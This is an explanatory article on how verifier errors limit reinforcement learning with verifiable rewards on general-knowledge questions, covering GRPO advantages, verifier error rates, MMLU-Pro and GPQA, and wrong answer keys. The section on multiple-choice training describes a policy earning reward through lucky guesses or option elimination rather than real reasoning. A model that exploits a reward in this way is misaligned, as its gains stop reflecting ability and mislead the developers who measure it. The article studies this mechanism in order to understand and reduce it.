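# How Noisy Verifiers Limit Reinforcement Learning on General-Knowledge Reasoning

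## What is a verifier, and what do MMLU-Pro and GPQA measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model to reason. The model, called the policy, answers questions whose correct answers are already known. An automatic checker, called the verifier, assigns rewards to the policy's answers, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. People don't have to write worked solutions or rate responses. The term comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe, and the method spread after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model.

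RLVR started with mathematics and programming, where a short program can compare two numbers or run code against tests. Researchers have since applied it to science, medicine, law and finance, where answers are often phrases or quantities with units. Verifiers make more mistakes with such answers, and those mistakes matter because the policy learns to produce whatever the verifier rewards. Researchers disagree about how much they matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found some that report an imperfect verifier is good enough and others in which training collapsed.

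### From a question to an update

At the start of a training step, the policy receives a question and writes a group of responses, each with its own reasoning and final answer. The responses differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The verifier extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the stored reference answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, without checking the reasoning.

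Most open reasoning models learn from these rewards through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores every response against the rest of its group. Call the average reward in the group $m$ and the standard deviation of the rewards $s$. A response $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets a score, its advantage, of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

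If two of the eight responses in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two right responses together gain as much as the six wrong ones lose.

The update then works on tokens, the words and word fragments of which a response consists. For each token the algorithm computes a ratio $\rho$: the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It adjusts the policy to increase the average, over all tokens and responses, of

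$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the favored direction. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a fixed earlier copy of itself.

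If the verifier rejects one of the two right answers in the group of eight, the other gets an advantage of +2.65 and the remaining seven responses get −0.38 each. Training then pushes the rejected right answer down as hard as the six wrong ones. If the verifier rejects both right answers, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it accepts both right answers and one wrong answer, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones.

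### Four sources of reward

A rule-based verifier is a program that uses fixed text and algebra rules to compare an answer with the reference answer. It might strip formatting, allow a small numerical tolerance, and test whether two expressions are equal.

A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer matches the reference answer. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) trained a small one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, writes out some reasoning and ends with true or false. In one example, the question asks for the work done in pushing a box. The reference answer is 4.9 J and the policy's answer is 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity in other units. The paper's rule-based verifier rejected the policy's answer, while the model-based one accepted it.

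A reference-free judge is a language model that assesses a solution without seeing the reference answer. It has to determine whether the solution is correct, which is harder than checking whether two answers mean the same thing.

A probability reward needs the reference answer but no checker. The policy reasons about the question, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer.

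### Measuring a verifier's errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. "Right" usually refers to the final answer alone. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, because anyone who wants the reward to track valid reasoning must also count a correct answer reached by bad steps as a false positive.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with these invented results:

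| | Verifier accepts | Verifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| 100 wrong answers | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) |

The true-positive rate is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.10, so their difference, J, is 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything, or decides by coin toss. J is more informative here than accuracy. In the group of eight above, a verifier that rejected every answer would be correct six times out of eight, yet the policy could learn nothing from it. Random errors shrink the average learning signal to J times its original size.

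Some verifiers give a graded score, such as 0.7, instead of a yes or no. Their quality is easier to express as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. For a yes-or-no verifier, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, which gives 0.85 for the table above.

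### The two benchmarks

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam of 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, including mathematics, physics, law, health and history. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built it, as they describe in *MMLU-Pro*, because the leading models' scores on an older exam, MMLU, had clustered at 86 to 87 percent. They ran eight small models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right. They then added harder problems from a science-education website and two existing collections, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options. As a result, 83 percent of the questions have ten options, and random guessing gets roughly 11 percent right. Reviewers found 844 wrong answers in the answer key and 2,266 cases in which an option marked as wrong was right.

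MMLU-Pro tests both reasoning and knowledge. GPT-4o, the best model at the time with 72.6 percent, did 19 percent better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of its errors and attributed 39 percent to flawed reasoning, 35 percent to missing subject knowledge and 12 percent to miscalculation. A higher score after training could therefore come from better reasoning or better recall.

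GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is smaller and harder. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working toward a PhD in the field scored 65 percent, while skilled non-experts scored 34 percent after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. The main set has 448 questions. It is part of an extended set of 546, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. Most researchers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions from the main set. Diamond includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

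The best models now score close to the maximum on both exams. Vals AI, an independent company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *MMLU Pro* (2026) leaderboard on September 1, 2026, with 92.38 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the company's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard that day with 95.45 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, another independent tester. Vals AI no longer runs either exam on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index on September 4.

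Research on noisy verifiers mostly uses far smaller policies, of roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the exams are still hard for them. Ma and colleagues trained models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters and report starting scores for some of them. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only had its initial training on text, scored 51.6 percent on MMLU-Pro and 26.3 percent on Diamond, barely above guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 47.7 and 29.3 percent. Models of this size have plenty of room to improve, but what helps a model of 7 billion parameters may not help one at the frontier.

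### How precise a score is

Grading a multiple-choice exam means finding a letter in the response and comparing it with the key. A simple text pattern does this almost without error, except when it finds no letter. In that case, Wang and colleagues' script picks an option at random. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, gives no points on Diamond unless the answer has the required form, and reports that badly formatted output can put a model below the score for guessing. In training studies that start from base models, part of a gain may therefore come from the policy learning to format its answer correctly.

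Errors in the answer key also seem to be a small problem, at least on GPQA Diamond. A model that scores 96.3 percent disagrees with the key on about seven of the 198 questions. If the key had many wrong answers, that score would be hard to reach unless the model had memorized them.

The larger uncertainty comes from the number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the exam has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is about

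$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 40 percent accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. On 1,000 questions it is about 1.5 points at 40 percent accuracy and 1.6 at 50 percent, and on all of MMLU-Pro it is about half a point. Epoch AI's measurements on Diamond agree with the formula. It found standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points for eight leading models, most of which scored well above 40 percent, where the formula gives smaller errors.

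A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 40 percent on Diamond is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 33 to 47 percent. When a study compares two trained models, both scores carry this error, and the standard error of their difference would be nearly 5 points if the results were independent. It is usually somewhat smaller because both models tend to fail on the same questions. Repeating the exam several times and averaging the scores reduces the randomness from the model's sampling, but not the error from which 198 questions the exam contains. Training adds further variation, since two runs that differ only in their random seed end with different results. A gain of two or three points on Diamond from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement, while the same gain on the full MMLU-Pro is well outside the sampling error.

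### Where the noise enters

This research uses MMLU-Pro and GPQA to measure how verifier noise affects the trained policy. The noise arises during training, when a verifier has to judge free-form answers to general questions, whereas grading on the two benchmarks is close to exact.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, name GPQA as an example of a dataset that permits a highly accurate verifier. To study noise on it, they had to add it themselves, by inverting the rewards of whole groups of responses at rates of 5 and 30 percent. They trained on the 250 questions left in the main set after removing the 198 Diamond questions. Training only on multiple-choice questions like these could avoid most natural noise, but with four options a pure guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, regardless of the reasoning before it, and most questions that people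 ask do not come with options.

Ma and colleagues built WebInstruct-Verified, a widely used source of free-form questions, for *General-Reasoner*. They started from about 5 million instructions that earlier researchers had gathered from sites such as StackExchange and from educational portals. They went back to the original web pages and kept only questions with a human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about 1 million questions with short answers that looked checkable, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each by subject, difficulty and answer type. Because mathematics questions dominated, Ma and colleagues removed those below university level.

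In the last step, Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted every remaining question eight times. Ma and colleagues dropped the questions it always got right, as too easy, and those it always got wrong, as probably faulty. The second cut must also have removed some sound questions that were too hard for the model. About 230,000 questions were left, covering mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities. Some are multiple choice. Others have a number, a matrix, a formula or a few words as the answer, and these are the ones a verifier can misjudge. The human-written answers can also be wrong, and then even a verifier that compares answers perfectly gives the wrong reward.

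## Why do verifiers with an answer key fail more often outside mathematics?

A verifier with an answer key only has to find the policy's final answer and decide whether it matches the key. In mathematics, most answers are numbers or expressions, and the rules of algebra can show whether two of them are equal. In chemistry, law or history, the answer may be a name, a quantity with a unit, a list or a phrase, and no fixed set of rules covers all the ways to write it. Rule-based verifiers therefore reject far more correct answers on general questions than on mathematics. The pattern is less clear for model-based verifiers, which on some benchmarks do worst in mathematics.

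### Finding the answer

Training prompts usually require the policy to put its final answer in a box or between tags, which a program then looks for. If the policy omits the box or tags, or adds a few words inside them, the verifier can reject a correct answer without comparing its meaning to the answer key.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how sensitive rule-based checkers are to such details by rewriting 4,990 mathematical answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and running the rewrites through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures in the default configuration of math-verify, a widely used library, so an answer could lose the reward because it ended with a period. Answers inside a box passed between 0 and 75.1 percent of the time, depending on the checker.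 Xin does not count the rejected boxes as defects, because some checkers expect another program to have removed the box already. But during training, the policy loses the reward whichever program is at fault.

Science questions make extraction harder because the responses are long and full of intermediate results. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and generated responses with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The responses averaged 4,553 tokens. An earlier version of the paper (2025) includes a physics question about a particle with constant acceleration. The response works out the velocity, position and path in turn, and gives the path in its last sentence as $x = \frac{3}{2}y + 10$. A verifier has to pick this equation out from the others despite small typesetting errors.

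### Units, names, lists and context

Units cause trouble even when the numbers match exactly. Ma and colleagues' rule-based verifier, for example, judged 4.9 J and 4.9 N·m to be different. A program can handle such pairs only if someone has given it the units and their conversions. Scientific notation causes a similar problem, since the same number can be written as 1.6 × 10⁶ or 16 × 10⁵. In Xin's tests, acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the four checkers.

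Numerical tolerance is also harder to set outside mathematics. A physics answer may differ by about 0.1 percent depending on whether the policy uses 9.8 or 9.81 m/s² for gravity. A verifier that accepts this difference will also accept 1915 when the reference answer is the year 1914, because the two differ by only 0.05 percent. Xin found this kind of error in a checker that allowed a deviation of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

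Algebra cannot show that two synonyms are equivalent. Li and colleagues' human annotators treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer. They accepted both systematic and common names for chemicals, and technical, everyday or Latin terms in biology. HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻ also denote the same ion, although one formula shows its structure and the other only counts its atoms. A rule-based verifier would need a dictionary for each field, whereas a language model has learned many of these equivalences from its training text.

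When an answer is a list, the verifier has to decide whether order matters. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, gathered 1,000 questions in general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. They found that language models used as judges often rejected a list because its items were in a different order from the reference answer, even though the order was usually irrelevant. GPT-4o judged 94.8 percent of responses with numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1 percent of those with several values. Telling the verifier to ignore order would make it accept wrong answers to other questions. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question where a response is wrong because it puts option A before option B.

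A yes-or-no verifier must also give either the full reward or none when a response lists only two of the three options in the reference answer. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their own right-or-wrong labels leave no room for partly correct answers. Judges also make more errors when a question has several right options. Llama-3.3-70B judged 78.0 percent of responses to such questions correctly, compared with 92.1 percent for questions with a single right option.

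Sometimes a verifier needs the question to tell whether two answers agree. In the physics example above, the reference answer is $y = \frac{2}{3}x - \frac{20}{3}$. The response's equation can be rearranged to give the same line, so it is right if the question asks for the path, but a strict examiner might reject it if the question asked for $y$ as a function of $x$. Similarly, if the reference answer to a legal question is "the plaintiff" and the policy answers "Smith", the two match only if Smith brought the case according to the question.

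Mathematics has cases like this too. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show a rule-based verifier rejecting 45° when the reference answer is π/4, although the question asks for an angle. When they used untrained language models as judges, they gave the models only the two answers, to keep them from overthinking the comparison, even though showing the question would seem to be the obvious remedy for such errors.

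### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

When the reference answer is wrong, a response earns the reward only if it matches that wrong answer. If no response in the group matches it, the policy learns nothing from the question. The wrong answer actively harms training only when the policy also tends to produce it.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) found incorrect and inconsistent answers in the training data for its science and mathematics model and built a filter to detect them. A strong open model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempted every question, and a second model judged whether its answer matched the key. About 80 percent of the questions passed on the first attempt. GPT-OSS-120B then made four more attempts at the rest, and another 8 percent of the data passed.

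That leaves about 12 percent of the questions, on which five attempts produced no match. The share of questions with wrong keys is probably lower, because the 12 percent must also include questions too hard for the solver and right answers that the judge failed to recognize. But some wrong keys may have passed, since the second stage required only one matching answer in four.

Answer keys in other subjects contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. They also describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as training data. Of these, 16.4 percent were right, but the reference answer was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. Keys for general questions are more likely to be incomplete, because a question such as "name one cause of the recession"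 has several good answers and the key may list only one.

Ma and colleagues filtered WebInstruct-Verified by dropping the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash always got wrong. This should have removed many questions with wrong answer keys, but it could not remove those where Gemini gave the same wrong answer as the key even once. The wrong keys that survive such a filter are therefore more likely than other wrong keys to reward mistakes that language models make.

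### How many right answers do rule-based verifiers reject?

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between mathematics and general questions. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question, from models with short and long reasoning. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the 8,000 responses agreed with its reference answer. To check GPT-4o, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, including 200 from WebInstruct-Verified. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 overall and 0.91 on WebInstruct-Verified.

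They tested three rule-based verifiers, all written for mathematics. The table gives each one's recall (true-positive rate). All the responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model at the time.

| Training set | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face (math-verify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
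| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The Verl verifier does worst on every set because it mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best of the three rejects 42 percent of correct answers, so a policy trained with any of them would often get no reward for a correct answer. Rewards for wrong answers would be rare, since at least 98 percent of the answers these verifiers accept on each set are correct.

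Errors in GPT-4o's labels could account for part of the drop in recall from 0.95 to 0.47, because a verifier loses recall when it correctly rejects a wrong answer that GPT-4o had labeled right. But GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's almost as well on WebInstruct-Verified as on mathematics, so label errors cannot plausibly explain a drop this large.

Recall also varies within mathematics. It is lowest on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of the four sets. Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as the model writing the responses gets stronger, because stronger models solve complex questions whose answers are harder to match. The low recall on WebInstruct-Verified is thus an extreme case of a problem that already exists in mathematics.

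The form of the answer seems to matter more than the subject. Yan and colleagues found that math-verify was 83.6 percent accurate on numbers, 72.0 percent on expressions, 19.4 percent on multiple-choice answers and 8.6 percent on strings of text. Half of the responses they tested are correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 50 percent. Scores far below that suggest that the researchers counted every answer math-verify could not parse as an error, whether the answer was right or wrong. The low scores therefore mostly show that math-verify cannot parse text, which it was not designed to do. GPT-4o was 90.8 percent accurate on the same strings. A rule-based verifier should be able to check a date in a history question about as well as it checks the answer to an arithmetic problem.

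### A smaller test with human labels

Yu and colleagues compared a rule-based verifier with General-Verifier, a model-based verifier from Ma and colleagues. They took questions from DeepScaleR and WebInstruct, sampled eight responses to each, and had people judge which were right. From each dataset they kept 50 questions that had both right and wrong responses. They then computed an AUC for how well each verifier's rewards separated right from wrong responses to the same question. The table also shows the J that each AUC implies.

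| | AUC, mathematics | AUC, general | J, mathematics | J, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| General-Verifier | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

On general questions, the rule-based verifier keeps less than a quarter of the learning signal that a perfect verifier would give. General-Verifier does better but still loses more than half. Yu and colleagues attribute its errors mainly to poor comprehension of complex responses and to verdicts that their program could not parse.

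Fifty questions is a small sample. If we assume that the AUC of individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 50 has a standard error of about 0.035. The gap between 0.95 and 0.61 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.69 is less certain. Yu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, a probability reward, which scored higher than both verifiers in this test.

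The AUC of 0.61 that Yu and colleagues measured for the rule-based verifier on general questions is lower than Huang and colleagues' recall figures would suggest. A recall of 0.47 with 98 percent precision implies a J of about 0.46 if half the responses are right, which gives an AUC of about 0.73. Differences between the two tests may explain the gap. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that had both right and wrong responses, which removed the questions that every response got right, and the answers to such easy questions may also be the easiest to match. The responses also came from different models, and people labeled one set while GPT-4o labeled the other. On mathematics the two tests nearly agree, since math-verify's recall of 0.94 on DeepScaleR corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97 and Yu and colleagues measured 0.95.

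Model-based verifiers vary too much in quality for a general ranking against rule-based ones on mathematics. Yu and colleagues rank the rule-based verifier slightly ahead, whereas Huang and colleagues found that General-Verifier, which is model-based, accepted 96 to 98 percent of right answers on the four mathematics sets, more than any of their rule-based verifiers, with precision of at least 98 percent. Another language model did much worse in a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, for a J of 0.90.

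### Do model-based verifiers also do worse outside mathematics?

Two benchmarks of human-labeled responses report the accuracy of model-based verifiers by subject, and neither shows that mathematics is easier to verify than other subjects. The first is Li and colleagues' VerifyBench. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second, SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 responses in each of five areas, of which 350 are real model responses and 150 are reference answers rewritten into an equivalent form. The table gives accuracy in percent. xVerify is a family of models fine-tuned to return only a verdict, without reasoning.

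| Verifier and benchmark | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, VerifyBench | 81.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 89.2 |
| General-Verifier, VerifyBench | 68.8 | 94.3 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VerifyBench | 77.9 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 54.6 |
| xVerify-8B, SCI-VerifyBench | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, SCI-VerifyBench | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

On VerifyBench, the two specialized xVerify models did worst on mathematics, accepting only 54 to 65 percent of correct answers, compared with at least 90 percent in every other subject. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model used as a judge, did worst in biology, accepting 29 percent of correct answers. On SCI-VerifyBench, mathematics and physics are the hardest subjects for both verifiers in the table, while GPT-5 scores 90.4 percent on the benchmark's general question answering section.

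Zheng and colleagues explain that showing two mathematical answers are equal can require work such as factoring an expression or expanding it into a series. In chemistry or biology, a judge that knows the relevant facts can often recognize the match at once. GPT-5 scored below 50 percent on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. This fits how the two kinds of verifier work, since a program can do algebra easily but can't match different words for the same thing, which is easier than algebra for a language model.

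These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose their test cases. Zheng and colleagues favored responses on which five language models disagreed, so their benchmark measures performance on hard cases. xVerify-8B scores 92.6 percent on physics in one benchmark and 55.6 percent in the other, a much bigger difference than most of those between subjects. Neither research group tested a rule-based verifier, so their results have no bearing on the steep drop in Huang and colleagues' table.

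A verifier's score also depends on the wording of its prompt. Yan and colleagues built a harder test set, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 responses on which their judges disagreed. GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.6 percent. Since 709 of the responses are wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues later reported 90.4 percent for GPT-5 and 90.3 percent for their own verifier with 8 billion parameters. Part of this improvement comes from the test setup, because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 62.4 percent in the original paper and 85.2 percent in the later one. Changing only the prompt lowered another model's score from 88.7 to 75.4 percent.

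On VerifyBench, which Yan and colleagues did not filter for disagreement, strong judges are only slightly less accurate on text answers than on numerical ones. Qwen3-32B was correct on 97.6 percent of responses with numerical answers and 92.6 percent of those with text answers. But a verifier has to check every response during training, and Yan and colleagues note that judging with a language model can take about as much computation as generating the responses. That favors small verifiers, which are less reliable: Qwen3-1.7B averaged 81.1 percent on the same benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B only 61.0 percent. How much accuracy a training run loses on general questions therefore depends partly on how much computing power its developers are willing to use for checking.

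### Would multiple-choice questions solve the problem?

Training on multiple-choice questions removes the problems with units and synonyms, because the verifier only has to compare letters. The verifier must still be programmed to look for those letters, and math-verify's score of 19.4 percent on multiple-choice answers shows that not every verifier is. The format doesn't correct wrong answer keys, and it introduces a new problem, because the policy can earn the reward by guessing.

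Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $n$ options on the rest. The share of its right answers that come from luck is

$$\frac{(1-k)/n}{k + (1-k)/n}$$

If the model knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses on the other 60 percent, it gets a quarter of those guesses right when each question has four options. That adds 15 points to its score, for a total of 55 percent, so about 27 percent of its right answers (15/55) are lucky. With ten options, guessing adds 6 points, and about 13 percent of its right answers (6/46) are lucky.

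The problem is worse for weaker models. If a model can solve only 20 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest, lucky guesses would make up half of its right answers with four options and 29 percent with ten. Lucky guesses are therefore most common on the questions the policy has most to learn from. If the policy guesses independently in eight responses to a question it cannot answer, at least one guess is right 90 percent of the time with four options and 57 percent of the time with ten. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that came before the correct guess.

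Even so, exact matching on multiple-choice questions compares well with a poor verifier of free-form answers. If we count every guess as wrong, even when it matches the key, exact matching with four options has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1/4, so J is 0.75. With ten options, J is 0.90. Both are far above the 0.22 and 0.38 calculated from Yu and colleagues' measurements on general questions.

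This calculation assumes that the policy either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but real models often fall in between. A policy that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time, even if it can't produce the answer itself. Training on such questions rewards elimination, which is of little use on questions without options. Removing the options would prevent elimination and most lucky guesses, but the verifier would then have to compare free-form answers again.

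## Why is reasoning harder to judge when the answer depends on facts?

A verifier that compares only final answers can't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound argument. To reward the reasoning itself, or to train on questions without a stored answer, developers need a reference-free judge, which must determine whether a solution is correct without an answer key. The judge can often check a mathematical solution by redoing the work, but in medicine, law or history it also needs accurate factual knowledge. A judge with no more of that knowledge than the policy will miss many of the policy's mistakes.

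### Recalculating a step and checking a fact

Suppose a solution goes from 3(x − 2) = 12 to x = 5. A judge can put 5 back into the equation, get 9 instead of 12, and reject the step. Now suppose a solution to a medical question states that protamine reverses the blood thinner warfarin. Protamine reverses heparin, a different blood thinner, but nothing in the question or the rest of the solution reveals the mistake. The judge must already know which drug protamine reverses. If it has learned the wrong fact, it will also reject correct solutions.

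In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested what helps a judge in each case. Three small commercial models read answers with explanations, written by open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and judged whether the answers were right. The judges' scores give equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that are easy and hard to judge from the answer alone. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

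They then rewrote the explanations in two ways. One compared each explanation with other solutions to the same question and pointed out disagreements. The other used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check every factual claim, and flagged the doubtful ones in the rewritten explanation. The table gives the range over the three open models.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
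|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with original explanations | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Change from comparing solutions | +0.02 to +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Change from checking facts | not tested | not tested | +0.05 to +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

The judges did worse on factual questions from the start, and comparing solutions reliably helped only in mathematics. This is probably because calculation errors vary from one attempt to the next, while a model that has a fact wrong tends to repeat it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer confidently but wrongly, comparing solutions made judging worse for two of the three models.

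Some of the difference may come from models' training data. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its intermediate answers were correct. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the classifiers' AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions built from background knowledge. The researchers suggest that mathematics made up more of the model's training data. If so, more training on other subjects might narrow the gap.

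### How much a judge improves the answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and judges. They measured each judge by its verifier gain, which is the judge's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy without a judge. This is the expected change in accuracy from sampling solutions until the judge accepts one, given enough attempts.

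If $a$ is the solver's accuracy, the definition can be rearranged to give

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a(1-a)\,J}{\text{share of solutions accepted}}$$

A judge with a J of zero therefore adds nothing, however high its accuracy. If a solver is right half the time and a judge accepts 80 percent of its right solutions and 10 percent of its wrong ones, 89 percent of the accepted solutions are right. If the judge accepts half of the wrong solutions instead, that share falls to 62 percent.

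Lu and colleagues compared predicted and actual gains for 144 solver-judge pairs. They let each solver try up to ten times, and the predictions became more accurate with more attempts.

The gains were larger on four of the nine benchmarks: AIME (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic), Sudoku, and 3SAT (a logic puzzle about making a set of conditions true). They were smaller on GPQA, the science and social science parts of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Lu and colleagues plot the gains by task but don't tabulate them, so the grouping is clearer than the size of the difference.

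Matrix multiplication is also in the group with smaller gains, although it involves no facts. A judge can recompute every entry of the product, but that takes as much work as solving the problem. A completed Sudoku, by contrast, is much easier to check than to fill in. Judges are most useful when checking is easier than solving, and checking the answer to a factual question usually requires the same knowledge as answering it.

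The question format may also make reasoning harder to judge. The four knowledge benchmarks are all multiple choice, while the mathematics problems and puzzles are not. With only a few options, a judge and a solver that are both wrong will often pick the same wrong answer.

### When judges reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge each other's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 MMLU-Pro questions and 901 "natural language reasoning" questions, which combine GPQA Diamond with two sets of logic questions. In all three domains, judges recognized correct solutions more often on easier questions. How often they caught wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. It depended mainly on the solver, and judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger solvers.

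The judges often solved the question themselves and compared answers. A simple model of this behavior explains much of the pattern. Suppose a judge gets a question right with probability $q$ and accepts a solution only if its answer matches its own. Let $c$ be the chance that the two agree when both are wrong. The true-positive rate is then $q$, the false-positive rate is $(1-q)c$, and

$$J = q - (1-q)\,c$$

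A judge that is right half the time has a J of 0.50 if its wrong answers almost never match the solver's, as with many open-ended problems. If both models pick wrong options at random, J is 0.44 with ten options and 0.33 with four. If they share a misconception and give the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time when both are wrong, J falls to 0.10. Factual questions can lower J both because the judge may lack the fact and because it may have learned the same falsehood as the solver.

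Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of this behavior by using another model to examine GPT-4o's reasoning when it rejected correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of these rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt at the question. The remaining rejections must have had other causes or contained mistakes that the examining model missed. The simple model also predicts more false positives on harder questions. Two judges that reasoned at length before giving their verdicts showed this pattern, but the ordinary judges did not.

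On hard questions, balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) leveled off around 0.65 in mathematics as judges became better solvers. It barely rose in the other two domains, and in natural language reasoning it was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Under the formula, this can happen when judges get the questions wrong themselves. A judge that always gets a three-option question wrong rejects every right solution and, if its errors are random, accepts half the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

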